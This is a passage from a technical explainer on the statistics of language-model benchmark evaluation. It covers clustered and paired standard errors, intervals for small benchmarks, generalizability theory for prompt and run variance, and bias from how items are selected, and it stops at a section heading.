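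Real groups are usually less uniform. The clustered standard error, which Miller takes from the social sciences, handles intermediate cases:

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(s_{i} - \bar{s})\Big)^2.$$

For each group $c$, the evaluator subtracts the overall mean $\bar{s}$ from each item's score, adds up the differences, and squares the sum. If the scores in a group tend to fall on the same side of the mean, the squared sums are large and so is the standard error. If the scores within groups are unrelated, the standard error is close to the ordinary one.

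Miller applied the formula to results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 unrelated ones. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62. Grouping made little difference on RACE-H, another reading test, where the standard error rose from 0.46 to 0.51.

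The formula needs a fair number of groups because it estimates how much groups differ by comparing them. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made by changing the names and numbers in templates. A small mathematics model answered the problems, and Qiu repeatedly drew samples of 100, varying the number of templates they came from. Qiu calculated one kind of interval by treating the problems as unrelated and another by resampling whole templates, which is the bootstrap version of clustering.

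| How the 100 problems were drawn | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, treating problems as unrelated | Coverage, resampling templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 problem each | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 templates, 2 each | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates, 5 each | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates, 10 each | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The intervals that ignored the templates stayed about 13.5 points wide, although the scores' standard deviation more than tripled. Resampling helped, but not enough with ten templates. In a similar test on SWE-Bench Verified, intervals from 40 tasks had 53% coverage when the tasks came from two software repositories and zero coverage when they came from one, because resampling a single repository returns the same tasks every time.

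Qiu's remedy is to learn from other data how alike the items in a group are, for instance from earlier systems' published results. If $\rho$ is the correlation between items in the same group and each group has $V$ items, the ordinary interval should be wider by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1 + (V-1)\rho}.$$

For GSM-Symbolic, $\rho$ was about 0.74, so with ten problems per template the interval must be 2.8 times as wide. Widening it raised coverage to between 93% and 98% in the draws with few templates. But for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, coverage was only 76% with ten templates. Qiu also warns that a $\rho$ from one model may not suit another.

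An evaluator can also group questions by the wrong attribute. MATH-500 has 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. Ordinary intervals covered the target 58% of the time when Qiu drew problems from only 12 combinations at a time, and 99% of the time when every draw kept the same mix of combinations. Grouping by subject therefore makes sense only if the subjects would change across the repetitions the evaluator has in mind.

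### Comparing two models on the same items

When two models take the same test, a hard set of items lowers both scores, and much of that shared bad luck cancels in the difference. For models A and B, the variance of the difference on an item is

$$\mathrm{Var}(s_A - s_B) = \mathrm{Var}(s_A) + \mathrm{Var}(s_B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_A, x_B).$$

The last term contains only the expected scores because the random variation in one model's answers is independent of the random variation in the other's. The more the same items are hard for both models, the more pairing reduces the standard error. For the deterministic Models A and B from the earlier example, the paired standard error of the difference was 2.1 points, compared with 2.6 when the two results are treated as if they came from separate tests.

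A paired comparison of two models requires each model's result on every item, or at least the correlation between the two sets of results. Two published scores with separate error bars provide neither, so Miller asks developers to publish paired differences with their standard errors and correlations.

Evaluators can also use the formula to calculate how many questions a test needs. Miller calculates that detecting a true difference of 3 points 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 969 independent questions under plausible assumptions and with no answer variance. On a test of 198 questions whose answers vary, taking ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest difference an evaluator can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

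When items come in groups, such as questions about the same passage, the evaluator should apply the clustered formula to the paired differences. Results near the significance threshold can also depend on which paired test the evaluator uses. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applied four tests to seven close comparisons between open models. The tests agreed on six, but in a comparison on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, an approximate test gave a p-value of 0.049 and an exact one gave 0.054, so the approximate result alone would not justify declaring a winner.

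### How large the two variances are in practice

Wang measured how much pairing and averaging help on real benchmarks, which Miller's formulas don't give. He used millions of item-level results from public leaderboards and his own experiments to calculate the paired standard error for every pair of models on a benchmark. Where he had several answers per item, he split this error into a question part and an answer part. His main charts leave out pairs whose difference was already beyond doubt.

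In these comparisons, answer variance was usually larger than question variance. On MATH-500, the standard error due to questions was typically less than half the standard error due to answers. Models trained on similar data by similar methods do poorly on the same questions, so pairing removes most of the question variance but none of the answer variance.

Pairing and averaging therefore reduce the standard error most when used together. Wang gives the example of two models that each score about 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. An unpaired comparison with one answer per problem has a standard error of 6 points. Pairing or averaging alone reduces it to 4 points. Using both reduces it to between 1 and 2 points, so the evaluator can detect differences of 2 to 4 points instead of 12.

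He also found that the total paired variance, with one answer per item, is usually close to $m(1-m)$. The standard error of the difference between two similar models is then about the same as the standard error of either score. He explains this with a statistical model in which both systems have the same chance of solving each item, and those chances vary across items so that question variance and answer variance each make up half of $m(1-m)$. Pairing cancels the question variance, and the two systems' answer variances add up to $m(1-m)$. A reader can use this rule to judge a published difference without item-level data. The rule roughly holds even for the two deterministic models above, where it gives a standard error of 1.8 points and the paired standard error is 2.1.

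This rule has exceptions. On multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, models that score near chance behave more like independent guessers, so pairing helps less. Two SWE-Bench entries departed from the rule because their system used a deterministic filter instead of generating a fresh answer. Some Llama results varied less between runs than Wang expected, and so had more question variance; he thinks faulty settings were probably the cause. The lower temperature on CRUXEval also made question variance the larger part of the total. For two fully deterministic models, all of the variance of the difference is question variance, and averaging repeated answers does not reduce it.

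All of Wang's data come from tests that mark answers right or wrong, and he didn't adjust for related questions. That adjustment would increase the variance from sampling questions on benchmarks such as DROP, so his finding is most reliable where the questions are unrelated.

### Why a training curve hides question variance

Developers often plot a model's benchmark score as training proceeds, using the same items at every point. If those items happen to suit one training method, they can raise its whole curve above another method's. A steady gap between the curves may look reliable, but it is therefore no evidence of how the methods would compare on other items. The fluctuations within a curve come from variation in the answers and from changes in the model during training.

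In Wang's example, two versions of a coding model started from the same checkpoint (a saved state of the model), and version B stayed ahead of version A on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench Verified. There was no meaningful difference in an unpaired analysis. In a paired analysis, the gap was 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. When he also averaged the results of five consecutive checkpoints, the gap was 3.5 standard errors.

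The curve gave the right impression here because the standard error due to questions was only about a sixth of the standard error due to answers, a ratio that can't be determined from the curve itself.

### Small benchmarks

Even with independent items, the usual interval can fail because it relies on the normal curve and on a standard error estimated from the score itself. A model with a true accuracy of 90% will get every item right on a 20-item benchmark about 12% of the time. The formula then gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, which excludes the true accuracy. A score of 19 out of 20 gives an interval from 85% to 105%, which includes impossible values. The bootstrap doesn't help with a perfect score, because redrawing from 20 right answers always gives 20 right answers.

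In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer and colleagues measured how often different intervals contain the true accuracy. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies using the normal curve for large samples.) They drew 100 accuracies evenly between 0 and 1, simulated 200 benchmarks for each accuracy at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items, and repeated this five times. At 100 items, nominal 95% intervals from the normal method contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and they did so less often on smaller benchmarks.

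They recommend two alternatives for a single model. The Wilson interval contains every accuracy $\theta$ for which the observed score $\bar{s}$ would not be surprising:

$$|\bar{s} - \theta| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}}.$$

The Wilson interval uses the standard error that each candidate accuracy would imply, so its width doesn't shrink to zero at a perfect score. For 20 right answers out of 20 it runs from 84% to 100%, and for 19 out of 20 from 76% to 99%. The other alternative is the Bayesian credible interval already calculated for the 500-item example, which treats every accuracy as equally plausible at the start. For 20 out of 20 it runs from 84% to 99.9%. On the 500-item example, the Wilson and Bayesian intervals are almost identical, and both barely differ from the usual interval.

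The simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian interval. They draw the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the interval uses as its prior, so its coverage is correct on average by construction. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions and found that its coverage generally didn't fall below the normal method's. The Wilson interval did about as well and needs no prior, so it seems the easier choice for a single score.

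Accurate intervals are harder to calculate for grouped items and paired comparisons. In the paper's simulations with grouped items, both the ordinary and the clustered normal intervals were too narrow on small benchmarks. Only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage at every size, and it was again the same model that had generated the data. For paired comparisons, the paper recommends a Bayesian method that allows for the correlation between the two models' results.

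Wang thinks the errors at 100 questions matter only at very high confidence levels, and a shortfall of 2.5 percentage points is small compared with the errors from ignoring templates. But many benchmarks report results for categories with far fewer questions. FrontierMath, a set of about 300 difficult mathematics problems, has 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems, which is too few for the normal method to be useful.

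### Modelling the difficulty of each item

Another approach is to describe every answer with one statistical model. Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalized linear mixed model, a type common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In a simple version, the probability $p$ that a system solves an item depends on the system's ability $a$ and the item's difficulty $b$:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b.$$

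A system with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance of correctly answering an item of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance for an item of difficulty 3. The analysis is "mixed" because it treats the systems as fixed and the items as random draws, and "generalized" because it works with the logarithm of the odds, which keeps $p$ between 0 and 1.

Keller and colleagues used a model of this kind to get their narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy. Its difficulty estimates can also help evaluators find faulty questions. On GPQA Diamond, the estimated difficulties were only weakly related to the question writers' ratings.

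The method also separates question variance from answer variance. A set of models averaged about 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. One task has questions about small tables, and the other has questions about whether arguments are logically valid. The models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their success varied more across table questions. An evaluator with money for more runs would do better to spend it on repeated answers to the logic questions and on new table questions.

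To get the narrower intervals, analysts usually make the extra assumption, among others, that item difficulties follow a normal curve. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a study of models in many languages, makes this assumption for differences between items, between languages and between families of models. It notes that leaving out the terms for these differences would treat related answers as independent and make the intervals too narrow. According to Keller and colleagues, evaluators can check some of the assumptions against the data.

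A deterministic model fits this description badly because its probability of answering each item correctly is 0 or 1, which corresponds to infinite odds against or for a correct answer. An evaluator with only one right-or-wrong answer per item from a single model can't separate the two variances, because every split gives the same total of $m(1-m)$.

### Comparing many models

Comparing every pair of models on a six-model leaderboard takes 15 tests, and each one can produce a false positive. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. Testing all six pairs at the 5% level produced at least one false positive in 19.2% of 2,000 simulations. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, reduced this to 4.2%.

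He then compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Their scores ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 paired differences were significant before correction, and three after it. In a mixed model, only two of those three were significant, because the third had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the corrected threshold of 0.0033.

His first mixed model allowed for differences between subjects but not between questions, and gave a standard error of 1.57 points for a difference. Adding a term for each question reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from an ordinary paired test. The software can also fail without warning. In an early simulation with weakly related items, it estimated the variance between groups as zero even though there was some grouping.

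Paired standard errors are also awkward to display, because each one belongs to a pair of models. Wang points out that some leaderboards calculate error bars by comparing every model with one fixed baseline. Two very similar models that differ from the baseline would both get wide bars, even though the difference between them is known precisely. He thinks one bar per model is still workable for total variance, because it was so similar across pairs.

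Neuhof and Benjamini offer intervals for ranks instead. Their simultaneous version corrects for all the comparisons, so with 95% confidence every model's true rank lies inside its interval. These intervals are wider than ones calculated for each model separately, but they remain valid when a reader picks out the top model after seeing the ranking.

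## Separating the variance due to questions, prompts and repeated runs

The formulas for sampled questions and answers assume a fixed prompt. If rewording the instructions would move the score by 3 points, the resulting standard errors don't include that effect, however many questions the benchmark has. A deterministic model always responds the same way to a given wording, but analysts can still include the effect of wording in a standard error if they first run the benchmark with different wordings.

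### How a fixed cause gets a variance

Suppose an evaluator writes ten versions of the instructions for the 500-item benchmark and runs the model under each. The ten scores differ, and each would be the same on a rerun. If the evaluator had no reason beforehand to expect any version to score higher than another, the versions are exchangeable in de Finetti's sense. Each version can then be treated as a draw from a larger set of wordings, and the spread of the ten scores shows how far the score under one wording tends to be from the average. Statisticians call this spread, expressed as a variance, the variance component for prompts. The usual formula likewise treats a deterministic model's fixed results on the questions as draws from a larger set.

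### Generalizability theory

Educational psychologists developed this method for school tests. A pupil's essay mark depends on the topic, the examiner and the day as well as on the pupil. In *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), Lee Cronbach, Goldine Gleser, Harinder Nanda and Nageswari Rajaratnam set out generalizability theory, which estimates how well one mark represents the average over all acceptable topics, examiners and days. They called this collection a universe. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, applies the idea to benchmarks, where people rarely care only about how a model did on one set of items, with one judge, on one day.

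A generalizability study (G-study) estimates the variance components. A decision study (D-study) then uses them to predict the standard error of untried designs, such as one with twice as many examiners and half as many topics.

Both stages depend on how the factors combine. Two factors are crossed if every level of one occurs with every level of the other, as when a model answers all 500 questions under all ten prompts. A factor is nested in another if each of its levels occurs with only one level of the other. Questions are nested in subjects, for example, because a chemistry question never appears under physics. Many designs include both crossed and nested factors. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), the writing tasks are nested in two task types, while the raters are crossed with both types.

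### Averaging over items, prompts and runs

In a crossed design, we can write the score on item $i$ under prompt $j$ in run $r$ as

$$Y_{ijr} = \mu + a_i + b_j + c_{ij} + e_{ijr}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average score, $a_i$ is how much easier than average the item is, and $b_j$ is how much the prompt raises or lowers scores on average across items. The interaction $c_{ij}$ is the prompt's extra effect on one item, for example when its wording makes the model misread that item. The last term, $e_{ijr}$, is the random variation in run $r$.

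Now average the scores over $n$ items, $m$ prompts and $k$ runs of each combination. The average contains $n$ separate item effects, $m$ prompt effects, $nm$ interactions and $nmk$ run effects. If all of these are independent draws, we divide each variance component by its own number of draws and add the results:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{Y}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item×prompt}}}{nm} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{nmk}.$$

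The prompt term doesn't depend on the number of items. A prompt that lowers every score by 3 points lowers the average by 3 points, whether the benchmark has 50 items or 50,000.

The following components are invented, to illustrate the formula: 0.10 for items, 0.0009 for prompts, 0.03 for item by prompt and 0.03 for runs. With 500 items, one prompt and one run,

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.10}{500} + \frac{0.0009}{1} + \frac{0.03}{500} + \frac{0.03}{500}} \approx 0.035,$$

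or 3.5 points. Miller's formula uses only the spread among the 500 answers, which has a variance of 0.16, and gives 1.8 points. It misses the prompt component because a single prompt shifts all the answers together and adds nothing to the spread among them.

| Design | Answers collected | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 items, one prompt, one run | 500 | 3.5 points |
| 500 items, one prompt, ten runs | 5,000 | 3.4 points |
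| 5,000 items, one prompt, one run | 5,000 | 3.1 points |
| 500 items, ten prompts, one run | 5,000 | 1.7 points |
| 500 items, divided at random among ten prompts | 500 | 2.0 points |

Three of these designs collect 5,000 answers, but only the one with ten prompts improves much on the original 3.5 points. The last design is nested, because each item appears under only one prompt. It achieves most of the improvement with a tenth as many answers, but the evaluator can no longer tell whether an item is hard in general or only under the prompt it got. For experiments in which researchers train models, Bouthillier and colleagues similarly recommended in 2021 varying many things at once, such as the data split and the random starting values, instead of holding most of them fixed.

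Reruns reduce the variance of a benchmark score very little if most of that variance comes from differences between items. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy* (2026) reports intraclass correlations between 0.59 and 0.95 for models on a code benchmark. The correlation here is the share of the variance in single answers that comes from differences between items. Unlimited reruns would therefore reduce the variance of the score by only 5% at a correlation of 0.95, and by 41% at 0.59.

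An analyst first estimates the run component from the differences between repeated runs of one item under one prompt. The scores of the ten prompts vary partly because of interactions and run effects that 500 items haven't fully averaged out. In the example, these contribute (0.03 + 0.03)/500, or 0.00012, which the analyst then subtracts from the variance of the ten scores to get the prompt component. If the evaluator ran each item only once under each prompt, the analyst can estimate only the sum of the interaction and run components, 0.06.

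Software that reuses stored responses can also corrupt the estimate of variance due to repeated runs. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, asked language models to judge the same answers three times. At first, 99.8% of the repeated requests returned a stored copy of an earlier response, so the estimated variance between runs was zero. An analyst who hadn't noticed this would have concluded that the judges were perfectly consistent.

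### How much prompts matter

Published estimates of the prompt's share of the variance range from under 3% to over half, partly because they are shares of different totals. In the invented example, the prompt component is 0.6% of the variance of a single answer but 74% of the variance of the 500-item score, because averaging over the items shrinks the other components.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) divides the variance of an average score by source. For MMLU, Messing tested three models on 200 questions with four prompt wordings and three temperatures, running each combination eight times. Differences between questions in the same category made up 72.2% of the variance, and differences between categories made up another 7.7%. All the terms involving prompts together made up 2.7%, and accuracy ranged only from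 83.9% to 85.3% across the four wordings. The prompt share would be larger with a single wording, because this design averages over four.

He also tested how best to use a fixed number of model calls. Under one plan, calls went to new questions until the questions ran out, and then to extra wordings. Asking each question three times with the same wording gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as that plan.

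The much higher estimates come from *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which studied the variance of single answers. The researchers automatically altered the text of public benchmarks, for example by adding typos, splitting words, inserting blank lines or quotation marks, adding a persona, or paraphrasing. A language model checked 2,400 questions altered in the riskiest ways and found only five that had lost information needed for the answer. Prompt changes accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open-weight models (which anyone can download) and more than a quarter in Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

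Their prompt share counts every change in an item's mark from one version to another. It therefore includes the item-by-prompt interaction and, because they ran each version only once, any variation between runs, so they treat it as an upper limit on the effect of prompts. The same calculation on the invented components gives 38%, but the part that moves the whole score is only 0.6%. A large prompt share doesn't necessarily mean a wide error bar, because many of the individual changes cancel out over 500 items.

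However, some prompt changes lowered overall scores. On average over six multiple-choice tests, the most harmful word-level change, such as typos or split words, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by about 6.5 points. The most harmful padding, such as blank lines or quotation marks around the prompt, lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by about 21.6 points.

Other parts of a set-up can matter more than prompt wording. Messing analysed 141 responses to AILuminate, a safety benchmark on which language models judge the answers. Differences between the three judges made up 43.8% of the variance of the average, and prompt wording less than 0.5%. A judge's general harshness or leniency doesn't average out over more items, so collecting more data can make an interval less trustworthy. Messing also ran simulations with Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes between pairs of model answers, and built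 ordinary 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt. Their coverage of the average over all three judges and five prompts was reasonable at 100 matches but only 78% at 2,000, because the extra matches had narrowed the interval around one judge's results.

When two models take a test under the same prompt, any effect the prompt has on both cancels out in the difference between their scores, as shared question difficulty does. The model-by-prompt interaction remains, because a wording may suit one model better than the other. Messing estimated the equivalent model-by-harness interaction on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks for agents that work through a computer's command line. Across 17 models and six harnesses, the interaction had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. This alone gives the difference between two models under one harness a standard deviation of about 5 points, which adding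 tasks can't reduce. The leaderboard's own intervals, which account only for reruns of the same tasks, separate four of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other, while Messing's intervals overlap for all 16.

Romanou and colleagues found that a single type of change altered the order of six open-weight models in 63% of cases, whereas Neuhof and Benjamini found that prompt wording hardly affected the MMLU ranking. Both findings can be true because Neuhof and Benjamini averaged over at least 57 wordings, while the 63% includes cases where one altered prompt swapped two nearly equal models. An evaluator who uses only one prompt does no such averaging, so a different prompt could swap nearly equal models in their ranking.

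### What the residual contains

The residual, which is the variance left after an analyst has accounted for every recorded factor, can be large. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potamitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) tested ten reasoning strategies on one small model, GPT-4.1 Nano. A strategy is a procedure for getting an answer from a model, such as sampling several solutions and taking a vote. They also compared 12 models with plain prompting. Both comparisons used six sets of tasks, including arithmetic puzzles, programming and sonnet writing, and they planned 30 runs of each combination.

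They then attributed the variance in item scores to benchmarks, systems, items, repeated runs and the number of tokens used, one at a time and in that order.

| Source of variance | Strategies | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks, systems, items and their interactions | 68.3% | 71.9% |
| Repeated runs | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Tokens used | 5.7% | 0.8% |
| Residual | 24.8% | 26.7% |

The roughly 1% of variance attributed to repeated runs appears to reflect only shifts common to a whole run. If one run solves item 7 and fails item 8, and the next does the reverse, the total score is unchanged and the difference goes into the residual. The low figure therefore doesn't mean that models nearly always repeat their answers.

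The unexplained quarter of the variance includes the effects of any deterministic causes that the investigators didn't record, so it doesn't measure the amount of pure chance in the systems. Potamitis and colleagues found that scores varied about as much at temperature 0 as at 0.7, so the random choice of tokens can't be the whole explanation. They suggest looking at how providers batch requests and at other details of the infrastructure, which could affect an answer deterministically.

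The researchers traced some of the variation between runs to the model's mistakes in judging its own progress. In the puzzle Game of 24, a player combines four numbers to make 24, and some strategies have the model judge its own partial solutions. When the researchers replaced those judgements with correct ones, the average score rose and the spread between runs narrowed.

The row for tokens shows how variance can move from "random" to "explained" without any change in the systems or their answers. Token use was the last factor added to the analysis, so leaving it out would have raised the residual for strategies from 24.8% to 30.5%. "Explained" is also meant only statistically here, since a run may use more tokens because it has already gone wrong.

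The same shift can happen with prompts. Suppose five of the ten prompts end with the word "Answer:" and five don't. Over a very large number of items, a deterministic model scores 83% under each of the first five and 77% under each of the others. The ten scores have a variance of 0.0009, and an analyst who hasn't noticed the ending reports a random prompt effect with a standard deviation of 3 points. If a colleague includes the ending as a covariate (an extra variable in the analysis), it accounts for all of that variance, and the prompt component falls to zero.

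The colleague's analysis is more useful, because the evaluator can now report separate scores for prompts with and without the ending. But the first analyst's figure of 3 points is still a fair description of the uncertainty for someone who picks a wording without knowing that the ending matters. If analysts kept adding covariates, they would eventually explain every answer of a deterministic model, because the item and the prompt together determine the answer. Unexplained variance is therefore not evidence that anything happened by chance. To use the standard error, an analyst only has to judge that the levels of the factor are exchangeable, given what they know.

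### Whether the prompts are a sample of anything

That judgement is much harder to defend for prompts than for items. Evaluators usually write a few prompts, and nobody has a list of all the prompts they might have written. Messing regards wordings as exchangeable only if they keep the task, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the scoring the same. He excluded a fifth MMLU prompt under this rule because it didn't ask for a letter as the answer, and many responses were cut off before they gave one. If he had kept it and marked those responses wrong, the prompt share of the variance would have been 70% instead of 2.7%.

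The exclusion makes sense for measuring knowledge, since a truncated answer doesn't show what a model knows, but it might not suit a study of careless prompts. The choice of which prompts belong to the population changed the result far more than any statistical refinement could have.

The typos and padding that Romanou and colleagues add are reasonable stress tests, but the resulting variance isn't an estimate of how much scores vary over the prompts that real users type. Their default setting gives every word a 50% chance of a typo, and their padding adds five characters at each end of the text. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 language models rate transcripts of mathematics lessons and compared the ratings with how much the pupils later learned. They estimate that the choice of model and prompt reliably accounts for only 15% of the error. They treat a few families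 of prompts as random draws, so the 15% may not hold for a prompting method unlike the ones they tried.

The results also depend on which panel the judge is drawn from. Anand calculated what share of the variation in benchmark scores would reflect general differences between systems if a single judge marked an unlimited number of questions. For MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the share is 0.600 if the judge comes from a panel of nine models that includes a deliberately weak one and an outdated one, and 0.798 if it comes from the main panel of six current models.

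Even for a well-defined population, a few prompts give a very rough estimate of the variance component. If prompt effects are normally distributed and four prompts show a standard deviation of 3 points, the 95% interval for the population's standard deviation runs from 1.7 to 11.2 points. With ten prompts and the same standard deviation, it runs from 2.1 to 5.5 points. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) had a similar problem with five models, four benchmarks and four scaffolds (harnesses). It estimated the generalizability coefficient, the share of the variation in average scores that reflects lasting differences between models, at 0.251, with an interval from 0 to 0.879.

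An evaluator who can't say what population the prompts were sampled from can treat them as fixed. Messing does this with models and temperatures because evaluators choose them on purpose, and the same reasoning applies to a prompt that a developer has tuned. The result then applies only to the listed prompts. With the invented components, the standard error for the average over ten fixed prompts is 1.5 points. For one fixed prompt it is 1.8 points, which matches Miller's formula, so the formula is correct for measuring accuracy under that prompt alone.

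The evaluator can then report the range of scores across the prompts. Romanou and colleagues give the gap between the best and worst versions within each group of changes. Averaged over six tests and four groups, this gap was 3.0 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12.7 for Llama 3.1 8B. A reader can use these figures without assuming that the prompts were sampled from a larger population.

The range of scores across prompts tends to grow as the evaluator tries more prompts. With the invented components and 500 items, the best and worst scores would typically be about 7 points apart with four prompts, 10 points with ten and 16 points with a hundred. The range also includes noise, so ten prompts that were equally good over the whole population of items would still typically differ by about 3.4 points from best to worst. A range therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports the number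 of prompts, how they were chosen and how many items each was tested on.

*Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues) estimates the whole distribution of a model's performance over many prompts. Unlike the range, a median or low percentile of this distribution doesn't keep growing as prompts are added, but it still describes only the kinds of prompts included.

When an evaluator has only a handful of handwritten prompts, as is usual, listing them and reporting the range of scores seems more defensible than estimating a variance component. A variance component is easier to justify when the evaluator can select prompts at random from a real collection, such as a log of the instructions customers have sent to a product, as Neyman selected census districts. The prompt component then estimates the variance across the prompts in that collection.

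## Finding errors that more questions do not reduce

An evaluator who tries several prompts can include their effect in the standard error. Other conditions usually stay the same throughout an evaluation, such as how people chose the items, the answer key, the memory available to a coding agent and the company that hosts the model. If one of these shifts the score, the standard error doesn't include the shift, just as it doesn't include the effect of the prompt when the evaluator uses only one. Adding questions only narrows the error bar around the shifted score.

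### Bias and variance

The bias of a score is the gap between the target quantity and the average that the score would have over the repetitions the analysis assumes. If $S$ is the score and $T$ is the target,

$$\mathrm{E}[(S-T)^2] = \mathrm{Var}(S) + (\mathrm{E}[S]-T)^2.$$

The left side is the mean squared error, and the last term is the square of the bias. The formula works because the error $S-T$ is the sum of two parts. The first is the score minus its own average, which changes from one repetition to the next. The second is that average minus the target, which doesn't change. Squaring the sum also produces a term containing the product of the two parts, but this term averages zero because the first part does.

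Suppose a fault in the marking script raises a model's score by 3 points on average, and the item scores have a variance of 0.16, as in the 500-item example.

| Items | Standard error | Typical total error | Coverage of the usual 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7 points | 6.4 points | 92% |
| 500 | 1.8 points | 3.5 points | 61% |
| 5,000 | 0.6 points | 3.1 points | Less than 0.1% |
| 50,000 | 0.2 points | 3.0 points | Practically zero |

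The typical total error is the root mean squared error. Beyond about 180 items, the bias contributes more to it than sampling does. The interval is most reliable on the smallest benchmark, because it happens to be wide enough there to cover the bias.

Whether a condition biases a benchmark score depends on what the score is meant to estimate. A harness that lowers a model's score by 3 points causes no bias if the goal is to estimate the model's accuracy under that harness.

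An evaluator can look for bias by rerunning the same test, replicating it with new items or a new set-up, or auditing individual items and answers. Which method works depends on where the bias comes from.

### How items get into a benchmark

A benchmark's authors leave out most of the questions they could have used, and the ones they keep may be easier or harder for a model than the rest. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the resulting error. Take a bank of $N$ items, of which $n$ are in the benchmark. Let $X$ be the model's score on an item, and let $R$ be 1 if the item is in the benchmark and 0 if it isn't. Then

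$$\bar{X}_n - \bar{X}_N = \rho_{R,X} \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma_X.$$

The left side is the benchmark score minus the accuracy on the whole bank. On the right, $\rho_{R,X}$ is the correlation between a question's inclusion and its score across the bank, and $\sigma_X$ is the standard deviation of those scores.

The formula follows from writing the benchmark score as the average of $R \times X$ over the bank, divided by the average of $R$, which is the share $f = n/N$. Subtracting the bank's accuracy leaves the covariance of $R$ and $X$ divided by $f$. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of $R$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. Dividing that by $f$ gives $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$, the square root in the formula.

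The formula does not require probability, so it holds for a deterministic model and a hand-picked benchmark. *Which distribution were you sampled from?* (Höltgen and Williamson, 2024) applies it to a machine-learning model's prediction errors on a fixed sample, which is very close to scoring a model on a benchmark.

Consider a bank of 10,000 items, of which a model can solve 80%, so that $\sigma_X$ is 0.4. If the benchmark contains 500 of them and the correlation is 0.05,

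$$0.05 \times \sqrt{\frac{9500}{500}} \times 0.4 \approx 0.087.$$

The benchmark score is about 88.7%, which is 8.7 points too high. The standard error for a random sample of 500 would be about 1.8 points.

In this example, even a correlation as small as 0.05 means that the benchmark includes 5.5% of the items the model can solve and only 2.8% of those it can't. This could happen unintentionally, for example if the benchmark's authors prefer questions with short answers that are easy to check and the model is better at those.

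Random selection keeps the correlation close to zero, typically around $1/\sqrt{N-1}$, which is 0.01 here. That produces a typical error of 1.7 points, which is the usual standard error with the finite-population correction. A correlation of 0.05 is five times as large, so it produces an error of five standard errors.

More items from the same bank help a little. With 5,000 items and the same correlation, the error falls to 2 points, but the standard error also falls, to 0.4 points, so the error is still the same number of standard errors. If the bank grows along with the benchmark, this benefit disappears. With 50,000 items from a bank of a million, the error is again 8.7 points, now about 50 standard errors.

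Meng measures the loss of accuracy with an effective sample size, the size of the random sample that would be equally accurate. For the 500-question benchmark, it is about 21. His example is the 2016 US presidential election, where survey data suggest a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. He calculates that answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would have estimated Trump's support no better than a random sample of about 400. He warns that collecting more data with this kind of bias makes people more confident in a wrong estimate.

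Nobody can estimate the correlation from the benchmark alone, because $R$ is 1 for every item in it. Meng could calculate it for the election only because the results were known by then. An evaluator with access to the whole bank can test the model on 300 items drawn at random. The model's score on them would have a standard error of 2.3 points and would probably be close to 80%, nearly four standard errors below the benchmark's 88.7%.

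Selection can also happen after the benchmark is finished. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, OpenAI tested its models o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because of infrastructure problems. Tasks that are difficult to run are unlikely to be a random sample. The possible error is limited, however, because only 23 tasks are missing. If a model scores 80% on the 477 tasks, its score on all 500 must lie between 76.3% and 80.9%.

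### The ImageNet replications

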